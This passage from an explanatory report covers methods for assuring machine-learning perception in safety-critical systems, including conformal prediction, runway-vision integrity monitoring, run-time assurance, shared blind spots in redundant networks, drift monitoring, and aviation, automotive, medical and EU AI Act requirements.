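With 99 examples and α = 0.1, the position is 100 × 0.9 = 90. Suppose the 90th score is 0.7. The program then reports every answer with a share of at least 0.3. If a patch gets a share of 0.55 for "pedestrian", 0.35 for "cyclist" and 0.10 for "lamp post", the set is {pedestrian, cyclist}, and the car should drive in a way that is safe for either.

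If the new image comes from the same source as the 99 examples, its score is equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the combined order. It therefore has a 90% chance of being among the first 90, in which case the set contains the right answer. This guarantee doesn't depend on how the network works, which makes it attractive for a black box.

The 90% is an average over all images, so the method can achieve it and still fail for a particular group. Suppose 95% of images show dry weather and 5% show heavy rain, and the set contains the right answer for 94% of the dry images but only 14% of the rainy ones. The overall rate is 0.95 × 94% + 0.05 × 14% = 90%, as guaranteed. If the car moves to a city where 30% of images show heavy rain, the rate falls to 70%. The guarantee no longer applies because the new images don't come from the same source as the calibration examples.

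Developers can protect a group they know about by calculating a separate threshold for it, if they have enough examples from that group. With only 8 examples, the threshold would be the 9th score, which does not exist, so the program has to report every possible answer. Guaranteeing a miss rate of at most α takes at least 1/α − 1 examples. For no more than one miss in 100,000, developers would need 99,999 examples, and all the misses could still happen in the rain.

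### Integrity monitoring, from satellites to runways

Aviation has long had a method for deciding from moment to moment whether to trust a position. It uses three quantities:

- the alert limit is the largest error that is tolerable for the operation
- the protection level is a limit on the error that the system calculates as it runs, allowing for faults it may have failed to detect
- the integrity risk is the permitted probability that the error exceeds the alert limit without a warning.

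If the protection level is below the alert limit, the pilot may use the position. Otherwise the system signals that it is unavailable, and the crew rely on other instruments.

Satellite receivers catch failures during operation with receiver autonomous integrity monitoring (RAIM), which needs more satellites than the minimum for calculating a position. *Visual Measurement Integrity Monitoring for UAV Localization* (2019) describes RAIM's two functions: checking whether the measurements are consistent with one another, and calculating the largest errors that this check might miss.

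A simple case shows the calculation. An aircraft has four independent height readings, each with a typical error of 1 metre, and uses their average. If one reading is wrong by f metres, the average is wrong by 0.25f. The readings then disagree by about 0.87f, measured as the square root of the summed squared differences from the average. The protection level is

PL = g × λ + k × σ

Here g is the error in the average for each metre of disagreement, 0.25/0.87 = 0.29. λ is the disagreement beyond which the check is reliable enough to catch a fault. σ is the typical error of the average when nothing is faulty, 0.5 metres, and k is how many multiples of σ the system must allow for to meet the permitted risk. If the permitted risk and the false alarm rate are each one in 100,000, and each reading has a one-in-10,000 chance of being faulty, λ is about 7.2 and k about 4.6. The protection level is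 then 2.1 + 2.3 = 4.4 metres. The pilot can use the height if the alert limit is 10 metres but not if it is 4, even if the height happens to be exactly right.

*Predictive Uncertainty for Runtime Assurance of a Real-Time Computer Vision-Based Landing System* (Valentin, Katz and colleagues, 2025) applies the consistency check to a neural network that finds the four corners of a runway in a camera image and estimates its uncertainty for each corner. A program works out which aircraft position and orientation best fit the corners, calculates where the corners should appear from there, and compares those points with the network's. Because the runway's real shape is known, if one corner is badly wrong, no position and orientation will fit all four.

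The best network located corners to within 0.5 pixels on average. Valentin and colleagues tested the check on a smaller network, with an average error of 0.8 pixels. This network had once placed the far end of a runway 184 metres too close, so they imitated the mistake across their validation images. The disagreement was clearly larger than in normal cases, and the check could reliably tell the faulty cases from the normal ones. The network was slightly overconfident, and they suggest increasing its predicted uncertainties by about 20% for safety-critical use. The check raises too many alarms when these uncertainties are too small and misses faults when they are too large.

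This work did not include a protection level. In August 2026, Bruvik, Valentin and colleagues added one in *Protection Levels for Vision-Based Pose Estimation* and tested it on a simulated runway 50 metres wide and 3 kilometres long, with typical errors of one pixel. The table shows the protection level for the distance along the runway's direction.

| Distance to runway | Points located | Orientation | Protection level |
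|---|---|---|---|
| 2 km | 4 | estimated from the image | over 700 m |
| 2 km | 4 | known from other instruments | under 140 m |
| 1 km | 4 | estimated from the image | over 400 m |
| 1 km | 20 | estimated from the image | about 32 m |
| 1 km | 30 | estimated from the image | under 26 m |

Four corners are clearly not enough. The sideways and vertical limits were much tighter, at 24 to 52 metres, but even 24 metres is about half the width of the runway. When the orientation was known, these limits fell at 2 kilometres to about 2.5 metres sideways and 6 metres vertically. The actual errors would usually be far smaller than these limits on possible error.

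The fault rate is the least well-supported number in the calculation. Satellite operators have years of records on how often satellites fail, but nobody has comparable records for networks that find runway corners. Bruvik and colleagues assumed that each corner is badly wrong once in 10,000 images, independently of the others. With four corners, the method can protect against only one faulty corner at a time. On their assumption, two or more would be wrong in about 6 images per 100 million, which is negligible against the permitted risk of one in 100,000. If the real rate were one in 1,000, double faults would account for 60% of the permitted risk, and at one in 100 they would be about 60 times the permitted risk.

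The independence of the errors is also doubtful. A network that mistakes some other line for the far end of the runway gets both far corners wrong, as in the 184-metre error. The check happened to catch that one, but the protection level for four corners does not cover it. Valentin and colleagues acknowledge that the check can't detect perfectly correlated errors. For example, four height readings that are all 40 metres too high still agree with each other.

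The approach suits runways because engineers know exactly what shape the camera should see. Pedestrians have no fixed shape or known position, so a car has much less to check its detector against. It can still check that a person doesn't vanish between two frames, or that the camera and the radar agree.

### Handing control to a simpler system

An alarm is useful only if it triggers a sensible response. In run-time assurance, a learned controller drives the car as long as a simple backup controller could still keep the car safe. Engineers verify the backup and the rule for switching to it by conventional methods, so the safety argument doesn't depend on the learned controller being right.

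Suppose a car travels at v = 14 metres a second, the backup can brake at a = 7 m/s², and it takes t = 0.5 seconds to switch over and apply the brakes. The car needs

v × t + v²/(2a) = 7 + 14 = 21 metres

to stop. With a margin of 2 metres, the rule is that the backup takes over when the nearest obstacle ahead is 23 metres away. A stricter version calculates every position the car could reach before the next check and switches if any of them is unsafe. Hodge and colleagues describe a design by Musau and colleagues that does this for a controller trained by trial and error. It looks a short time ahead and passes control to a safety controller if it finds a possible unsafe state.

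Volvo's emergency braking is a familiar system of this kind, although it was not built to supervise a learned controller. It did well in Volvo's simulations of the Tempe crash, but those assumed perfect sensors, and sensing is the weak point of this arrangement. The switching rule depends on detecting an obstacle 23 metres ahead. If it relies on the same detector that missed the woman under the umbrella, the backup never takes over. Radar or lidar can measure the distance without identifying the obstacle.

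The system also needs a fallback. An aircraft on a landing approach can climb away, and a hospital can ignore a doubtful sepsis score and rely on its staff. A car can usually slow down, but stopping in a fast lane or on a railway crossing may be more dangerous than continuing. An infusion pump that stops may deprive a patient of a drug they need. Engineers have to design such systems to keep a safe option available, for example by making the car slow down before it enters a stretch where it can't stop safely.

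Some researchers let learned models devise the fallback. FORTRESS, which Hodge and colleagues describe, uses large general-purpose models to help plan an escape when a robot meets an unfamiliar situation. It accepts a plan as safe if the plan does not come close to a known type of failure. This makes the robot more flexible, but it replaces what was supposed to be a verified component with a learned one, and the list of known failures may be incomplete.

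### Two networks with the same blind spot

Engineers often protect against failure by installing two components that do the same job. If two detectors each miss 1% of pedestrians and their misses are independent, both miss only one pedestrian in 10,000. But suppose half of each detector's misses are people under tilted umbrellas, whom neither has learned to recognise. Both detectors miss all of these people, who make up 0.5% of pedestrians, so the pair misses about one pedestrian in 200. Adding the second detector then only halves the number of misses, whereas it would cut them a hundredfold if the misses were independent.

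Real networks do share errors. Guo's main classifiers all got some of the same ImageNet images wrong, and bad labels explained only some of these shared errors. Networks trained on similar data learn similar features and have similar gaps. The separately written programs in Knight and Leveson's experiment similarly failed on the same difficult inputs.

Changing the network's design or its random starting values is therefore a weak form of redundancy. A second system is more likely to catch the first one's mistakes if it uses a different sensor, learns from data from a different source, or performs a different task, such as detecting any obstacle instead of identifying pedestrians. Even then, heavy rain can degrade a camera and a lidar at once. Developers should measure how often the two systems fail together, because multiplying their separate error rates can be badly misleading.

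### People as monitors

When engineers can't build a reliable monitor, they often ask a person to do the job. The safety operator in Tempe was looking down until about a second before the crash, and the remote assistant who answered Waymo's question about the school bus gave the wrong answer. In the experiment by Jabbour and colleagues, clinicians were supposed to catch the model's errors, but predictions from a deliberately biased model made them less accurate.

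Of these, the clinical result is the strongest evidence because the experiment was randomised. The two road cases show that a supervisor can fail, but they do not show how often, because nobody reports it when an operator takes the wheel in time.

Supervising such a system is hard, probably in part because failures are rare. If a detector misses one pedestrian every ten hours, the operator has to watch for ten hours to catch one miss. If 526 of every 527 alarms are false, a supervisor who depends on them will be right to ignore almost every one. Attention doesn't help if the alarm comes too late for the driver to brake, as may have happened with some of Tesla's visibility alerts.

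People monitor a system better when they have time and their own source of information. A doctor can examine a patient whom the sepsis model has scored as low-risk, and may notice what the model missed. A remote assistant who sees only what the car's cameras show is less able to notice the car's mistakes. A company that relies on supervision in its safety case should measure it like any other safeguard, for example by staging failures in a simulator and counting how many the supervisors catch in time.

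### Drift after release

Some failures build up over months, and a monitor that checks one frame at a time may miss them. Hodge and colleagues contrast a lighting failure in a warehouse, which a robot has to detect at once, with plants that slowly grow taller around a farm robot.

*Monitoring Machine Learning Systems* (Naveed, Barnett and colleagues, 2025) reviews 136 academic and industry publications on monitoring models after release. It distinguishes data drift, where the inputs change, from concept drift, where the right answer for a given input changes. A detector trained in summer faces data drift when people start wearing winter coats. A sepsis model faces concept drift if doctors adopt a new definition of sepsis, even if the patients stay the same.

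The direct way to catch failures is to compare the model's answers with the truth, which is often unavailable. A hospital eventually learns which patients had sepsis, but if a car fails to detect a pedestrian and passes safely, its operators may never learn of the error. Naveed and colleagues report that teams therefore monitor changes in the inputs or in the model's answers instead. For example, an alarm might go off if the share of frames in which the model detects a pedestrian falls from 12% to 8%.

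The substitute can cause false alarms and miss real failures. The share may fall because schools have closed for the summer, and a detector can lose accuracy on umbrellas without any visible change in the total. Concept drift may leave the inputs unchanged. *ODP-Bench* (2025) tested ten methods that try to predict a model's accuracy on new data without labels, using 1,444 trained models and 29 test sets. The methods worked on some changes, such as artificial blur and noise, but not on all kinds of real-world change. Teams therefore need to label a random sample of recent inputs by hand, including ones that caused no alarm.

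When a team finds something new, the National Academies recommend collecting data on it, retraining the component, and adapting the software that uses its output. Systems in open environments need to keep repeating this process because new vehicles and habits keep appearing. Each time, the monitors also need updating. Their conformal threshold, stated uncertainties and feature distances all came from the old network, so the team has to calculate and test them again before the new one goes on the road.

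## What regulators and standards ask for

A company that has tested, inspected and monitored its detector still has to convince outsiders that the product is safe enough. For conventional software, it can show an assessor how each requirement leads to code and tests. Regulators and standards bodies are now working out what developers should show when a learned component can't be traced this way. The resulting documents include laws, proposals, guidance on what evidence an authority expects, and voluntary standards, which bind a company only if a law or contract requires them.

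### Aviation's W-shaped process

Aviation has some of the most detailed guidance. *Finding Common Ground For Airborne Machine Learning Certification* (Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer, 2025) reports that manufacturers want machine learning for tasks that conventional engineering can't readily solve, such as seeing in poor visibility. But *Formulating a Learning Assurance Based Framework for AI Based Systems in Aviation* (2026) considers existing aviation standards insufficient for machine learning systems, because those standards assume that development starts from requirements rather than data.

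In March 2024 EASA published Issue 02 of a concept paper that sets out an alternative called learning assurance. The paper covers systems that assist people (Level 1) or work together with them (Level 2).

Engineers often draw conventional development as a V that runs down from requirements to code, then back up through tests to the requirements. EASA's diagram for machine learning is a W because developers go down and up twice, once for the trained model and once for the version installed in the aircraft.

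| Step | What the developers do |
|---|---|
| 1. Requirements | Define the operating domain and write requirements for the component and its data |
| 2. Data management | Collect, label and prepare the data, then divide them into training, validation and test sets |
| 3. Learning process management | Choose the type of model, the loss function and the performance targets |
| 4. Training | Train the model and compare versions on the validation set |
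| 5. Learning process verification | Measure the trained model's performance on the test set |
| 6. Implementation | Convert the model to run on the aircraft's hardware |
| 7. Verification of the installed model | Repeat the tests on the converted model and connect it to the real sensors |
| 8. Verification of the verification | Check that the data and the tests covered everything they should have |
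| 9. Requirements verification | Test the component in the complete system against the requirements from step 1 |

The second half of the W catches changes like the rounding that made the three-unit network miss the woman under the umbrella. If a conversion alters the model's behaviour, the developers have to assess the conversion as part of training and verify the model again.

If a model fails in step 5, the developers may go back and add data, but EASA warns that they may then need a new test set. EASA does not yet accept systems that keep learning in service.

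### What EASA asks of the data

Under EASA's objective DA-04, developers write down requirements for the data, including where they come from, how people label them, how complete and representative they must be, and how independent the test set must be. The imaginary company would then have written down its rule that labellers should box only pedestrians with visible heads, and somebody else could challenge it.

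Under DM-07, developers should check the data against these requirements throughout the project. EASA suggests methods such as counting the examples of each combination of conditions and comparing the data with a target distribution, for instance with the chi-squared test. Stefani and colleagues found this test too sensitive for very large data sets.

EASA accepts that such methods may be too shallow for images, since nobody can list every possible background. One alternative is a program that estimates how likely a data set is to come from the operating domain. This is out-of-distribution detection applied to whole data sets, so it may share the weaknesses of run-time detectors.

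Under DM-08, developers reassess the operating domain after verifying the installed model and confirm that the test data cover all of it. Under LM-16, performance tests should also cover all pairs of parameters in the domain. Tests that cover every pair can still miss a combination of three, such as an umbrella on a rainy night. The concept paper also leaves it to developers to justify how finely to divide each parameter and how many examples each pair needs.

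The firmest data requirement is that the test set be independent, which for safety-related uses means it may not share any data points with the other two sets. But successive video frames are different data points, so a developer could literally meet this requirement and still have the kind of leakage that inflated scores on the NAVSIM driving benchmark.

None of these checks will find a condition that is missing from the parameter list. EASA's main safeguard is DA-07, under which specialists review the list, the ranges and the connections between parameters. Whether umbrellas get onto the list therefore depends on a reviewer thinking of them.

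### Generalisation bounds

Under LM-04, developers should provide a generalisation bound, which is a limit on how much worse a model may perform in service than in development. Under LM-14, they should check the bound on the test set. If the error rate is E_in on the training data and E_out in service, the gap is G = |E_out − E_in|. Under the bound, G is smaller than some value ε with probability at least 1 − δ.

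The concept paper gives a classic formula for ε:

ε = √[(d × ln(2N/d) + ln(1/δ)) / N]

N is the number of training examples. The VC dimension, d, measures how flexible the type of model is. It is the size of the largest set of inputs that models of that type can sort into two classes in every possible way.

Suppose N is 200,000, δ is 5% and d is 100,000, which is low for a network with millions of parameters. The formula then limits the gap to 83 percentage points, which is useless. Lowering that limit to one point would require about 12 billion examples. EASA acknowledges that such bounds are often too large for neural networks unless developers have an unreasonable amount of data.

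It suggests calculating a bound from the test set instead, so that the bound does not depend on d. A standard formula for n test examples is ε = √[ln(2/δ) / (2n)]. For the imaginary detector's 20,000 test pedestrians, ε is about one percentage point. The detector missed 1% of pedestrians in the test, so with 95% confidence it misses no more than about 2% in service.

That is a respectable result, but it holds only if the test pedestrians are a random sample of the people the car will meet. The company's crews recorded mostly in dry weather, so the bound gives no assurance about performance in rain. A developer could meet LM-04 with correct mathematics and still have a coverage failure.

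### From guidance to aviation rules

EASA can refer to Issue 02 when it sets conditions for an individual certification project, but Issue 02 is not a regulation. On 10 November 2025 EASA proposed general rules in NPA 2025-07, a notice of proposed amendment. *Artificial intelligence trustworthiness*, EASA's plan for this work, bases the rules on Issue 02 and postpones adapting them to fields such as airworthiness and air traffic control.

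EASA described the proposed rules in Halldale's *Navigating the Runway*. Developers would have to define an operating domain and ensure that their training, validation and test data accurately represent it. The rules would at first limit how critical a function AI may perform. Models could change only through a controlled and documented update.

According to AVweb's *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit*, comments closed in March 2026, and EASA had not yet responded to them by September. A second proposal will connect the general rules to the existing regulations for each field. EASA had planned to issue it in 2026 (Bailey, 2025, *EASA Opens First Artificial Intelligence Consultation*) but had not yet done so by September.

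EASA (2026) released Proposed Issue 03 of the concept paper on 3 June 2026, for comment until 12 August. It extends the guidance to models that learn by trial and error, AI based on explicit rules, and advanced automation (Level 3), where a human may supervise remotely or not at all.

Industry is writing its own standard, called ED-324 in Europe and ARP6983 in the United States. The standards bodies EUROCAE and SAE International set up a joint committee in 2019 and consulted on a draft in August and September 2025. SAE International and EUROCAE (2025) were then aiming to publish in June 2026. EUROCAE's *Annual Report 2025* (2026), published that month, still listed the standard as under development, and EUROCAE's *WG-114* gives a target date of 31 December 2026. Until these projects are finished, a manufacturer has to agree with EASA, case by case, on what evidence is enough.

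### Road vehicles

Carmakers use three ISO documents, each covering a different part of the problem. ISO 26262 deals with malfunctions, such as a memory fault that changes a parameter. When the imaginary car missed the woman under the umbrella, its camera, processor and program all worked as designed, so there was no malfunction.

ISO 21448, published in 2022, covers that case. It concerns the safety of the intended functionality (SOTIF), meaning hazards that arise because a system's specification or performance is inadequate even though nothing is broken. A condition that exposes such a weakness is a triggering condition, and here it is the tilted umbrella. The standard sorts driving scenarios into four groups:

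| | Not hazardous | Hazardous |
|---|---|---|
| Known | Confirm by testing | Change the system or restrict its use |
| Unknown | No direct action | Search for these scenarios and make them known |

Developers try to shrink both hazardous groups. Umbrellas belonged to the unknown group before the accident. The standard asks developers to argue that the remaining risk is acceptable, and they choose and justify the target themselves, for example from accident statistics for human drivers. Showing that a system meets the target is difficult because, as Kalra and Paddock calculated, the rarest hazards take hundreds of millions of miles to show up.

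ISO/PAS 8800 appeared in December 2024 and applies the ideas of both standards to AI components. Developers derive requirements for the component from the vehicle's safety goals, then derive requirements for the data from the component's requirements. The data set has its own life cycle, in which developers specify, design and check it, analyse how its gaps could cause harm, and maintain it after release. The document also covers monitoring in service and the argument that the component is safe enough.

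ISO/PAS 8800 adopts the idea of data set specifications, which Salay and Czarnecki had proposed in 2018 to fill a gap in ISO 26262. ISO/PAS 8800 is a publicly available specification, which ISO issues quickly to meet an urgent need and must later convert into another type of document or withdraw.

### Functional safety in other industries

The 2010 edition of IEC 61508, the general standard on which ISO 26262 is based, addresses AI only briefly. It lists AI as a technique for correcting faults and recommends against that use at SIL 2 and above.

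ISO/IEC TR 5469, a technical report from 2024, gives engineers a way to classify their problem. It asks first what the AI does. A model that makes decisions within a safety function is a more serious matter than one that helps engineers during development, or one that is well separated from anything safety-related. The report then distinguishes three classes of technology:

- Class I: engineers can develop and review it under existing functional safety standards
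- Class II: it can't fully meet those standards, but engineers can identify other methods that provide the necessary properties
- Class III: nobody knows a set of methods that would be enough

A small decision tree could belong to Class I, since engineers can read every branch. A neural network that detects pedestrians is in Class II at best, and only if its developers show that their additional methods compensate for the missing ones. Otherwise it is in Class III. The report provides no test for whether the additional methods are enough.

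A technical report also contains no requirements, so a company can't comply with or violate it. The committee has been developing a successor, ISO/IEC TS 22440, with separate parts for requirements, guidance and examples. As a technical specification, it can contain requirements that an assessor can check.

### Medical devices

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) decides whether many medical devices can go on sale. In January 2025 it issued draft guidance on devices with AI functions. The draft recommends that manufacturers show that their data represent the device's intended patients, for instance in age, sex, ethnicity and severity of disease, and that they report performance for relevant subgroups.

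These recommendations address failures like those in the chest X-ray studies. Testing at separate hospitals could have exposed the pneumonia network that recognised where an X-ray came from. Subgroup results would have exposed the network that did badly on collapsed lungs without a chest drain, but only if the manufacturer had thought to treat drains as a subgroup. Drains are harder to check than age or sex, which every hospital records, because somebody had to label them by hand.

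In 2022 Congress gave the FDA a way to handle retrained models without reviewing every new version or approving changes it hasn't seen, and final guidance followed in December 2024. A manufacturer can submit a predetermined change control plan with the device. The plan describes the intended changes, how the manufacturer will make and test them, and what risks they bring. If the FDA authorises the plan, the manufacturer can release the changes it covers without a new application.

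Suppose a hospital network buys a new type of X-ray machine. The plan might allow the manufacturer to retrain its model on 5,000 images from the new machine and release the new version if detection does not get worse on any listed subgroup or on images from the old machines. Otherwise, the manufacturer keeps the old version. Writing down the test before anyone knows the results makes it harder to choose a favourable measure afterwards, but the plan can protect only the subgroups it lists.

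FDA guidance is not binding, so a manufacturer can propose another way to meet the law. An authorised plan is stricter, because changes outside it may need a new application.

### Article 10 of the EU AI Act

Article 10 of the European Union's AI Act requires training, validation and test data for high-risk systems to be "relevant, sufficiently representative, and to the best extent possible, free of errors and complete". The data must suit the system's purpose and take account of the place and setting in which people will use the system. Developers must also look for gaps in the data and decide how to address them.

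The European Commission's first draft, from 2021, required data to be representative, free of errors and complete. Companies objected that no large data set could meet that standard, and the evidence supports them. Even ImageNet's heavily used validation set has at least 2,900 wrong labels among its 50,000 images. The final wording is achievable, but "sufficiently" and "to the best extent possible" leave much open to interpretation. Lawmakers expected technical standards to supply the detail.

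Those standards were late, and the EU postponed the duties, so developers of high-risk systems don't yet have to comply with Article 10. According to *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (The National Law Review, July 2026), the law making the change took effect on 27 July 2026. The duties will apply from 2 December 2027 to uses that the Act lists as high-risk, such as safety components in the operation of critical infrastructure, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products that already fall under EU safety legislation.

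Under the Act, the EU must instead take the Act's requirements into account when it writes rules for aircraft and cars. EASA's proposal is the result for aviation, and EASA presents it as a response to the part of the Act that contains Article 10.

### A safety case for one condition

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. It starts with a claim about the whole system and divides that claim into smaller ones until each is specific enough for evidence to support. This resembles the traditional practice of tracing requirements to code, but the links in a safety case are arguments that a reader has to judge.

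In 2021, Hawkins, Paterson and colleagues at the University of York published Assurance of Machine Learning for use in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS), a method for assuring learned components. Its six stages are scoping, safety requirements, data, learning, verification and deployment. Each stage produces documents and part of the argument. The table shows one branch of that argument for the imaginary pedestrian detector, with invented targets.

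| Part of the argument | What it states | AMLAS stage |
|---|---|---|
| Claim about the car | In cities, at up to 50 km/h, the risk of hitting a pedestrian stays below the company's target | Scoping |
| Claim about the detector | It finds pedestrians before they are within 23 metres and misses at most one in 1,000 | Scoping |
| Claim about one condition | This also holds for people under umbrellas in heavy rain | Safety requirements |
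| Claim about the test data | They include enough such people, with correct labels, and none from the training recordings | Data |
| Evidence from testing | The detector found all 3,000 people under umbrellas in the test | Verification |
| Evidence from the car | The result was the same on the production camera and processor | Deployment |

The 3,000 comes from the 3/n rule, counting each person once. The company's original test set contained only four people under umbrellas. Even if the detector had found all four, the 95% upper limit on its miss rate would have been 53%, because (1 − 0.53)⁴ is about 0.05. Anyone who tried to fill in this branch would have seen that the evidence did not support the claim, despite the overall score of 99%.

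The company would then have to choose between recording more people, keeping the car off the road in heavy rain, and adding a radar that detects obstacles of any kind. Whatever it chooses, it will still rely on some assumptions, such as that the 3,000 people hold their umbrellas roughly as other people do. The safety case should state this assumption, and the company can check it against recordings from cars in service.

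AMLAS is a research method, and following it doesn't earn a company any approval. If nobody thinks of umbrellas, the safety case will have no branch for them and may still look complete.

Safety cases have a mixed record even for conventional machines. In 2006 a Royal Air Force Nimrod caught fire over Afghanistan, and all 14 people on board died. The official review by Charles Haddon-Cave (2009) found that the aircraft's safety case had missed the danger, partly because the people preparing it assumed an aircraft with 30 years of successful flying was safe. Nancy Leveson, a safety engineer at MIT, argued in *The Use of Safety Cases in Certification and Regulation* (2011) that people who set out to show that a system is safe tend to find evidence that it is. She would rather have them look for ways it could be unsafe.

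### No number for sufficient coverage

None of these documents states how much of the operating domain the data must cover.

| Document | Force in December 2026 | What counts as enough |
|---|---|---|
| EASA concept paper, Issue 02 | Guidance | All pairs of parameters, to a level the developer justifies |
| ISO 21448 and ISO/PAS 8800 | Voluntary | Targets that the developer sets and justifies |
| ISO/IEC TR 5469 | Voluntary, without requirements | Not defined |
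| FDA draft on AI-enabled devices | Recommendations | Data that represent the intended patients |
| AI Act, Article 10 | Law, with high-risk duties postponed | "Sufficiently representative" data |
| AMLAS | Research method | Evidence that supports the claim |

A requirement to cover 95% of all combinations would mean little, because a developer could meet it by dividing the domain more coarsely. The right amount of coverage also depends on how much harm a mistake would do and how hard the condition is for the network. Following the findings of MLEAP, a project it commissioned, EASA says developers must assess completeness case by case.

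The drawback is that two assessors can reach opposite conclusions from the same data, and a developer under pressure can adjust the target to suit the data. Safety integrity levels at least give everyone the same limit on dangerous failures, although testing alone can't show that a component meets the strictest ones. A regulator could reduce the problem, without setting a universal number, by requiring developers to fix their parameters, divisions and thresholds before collecting data and to have someone independent approve them. EASA goes part of the way by advising developers to set the requirements for a statistical technique before choosing it, so that they don't justify the choice afterwards.

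The European Cockpit Association, which represents pilots, told Halldale that black-box systems are unsuitable for safety-critical uses and that AI should meet the same standards as any other aircraft system. Taken literally, the first claim would exclude almost every neural network that processes images, including ones that might warn a crew of a danger they had missed. The association makes a stronger point when it says that calling a system AI is no reason to accept less control over it.

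EASA's approach is to limit how critical the first machine-learning systems may be and to keep people in charge of them. In a paper for aviation authorities in Asia and the Pacific, EASA (2026) acknowledges that placing a human in the loop is not enough, and advises the authorities to ask whether people can realistically do what is expected of them when something goes wrong.
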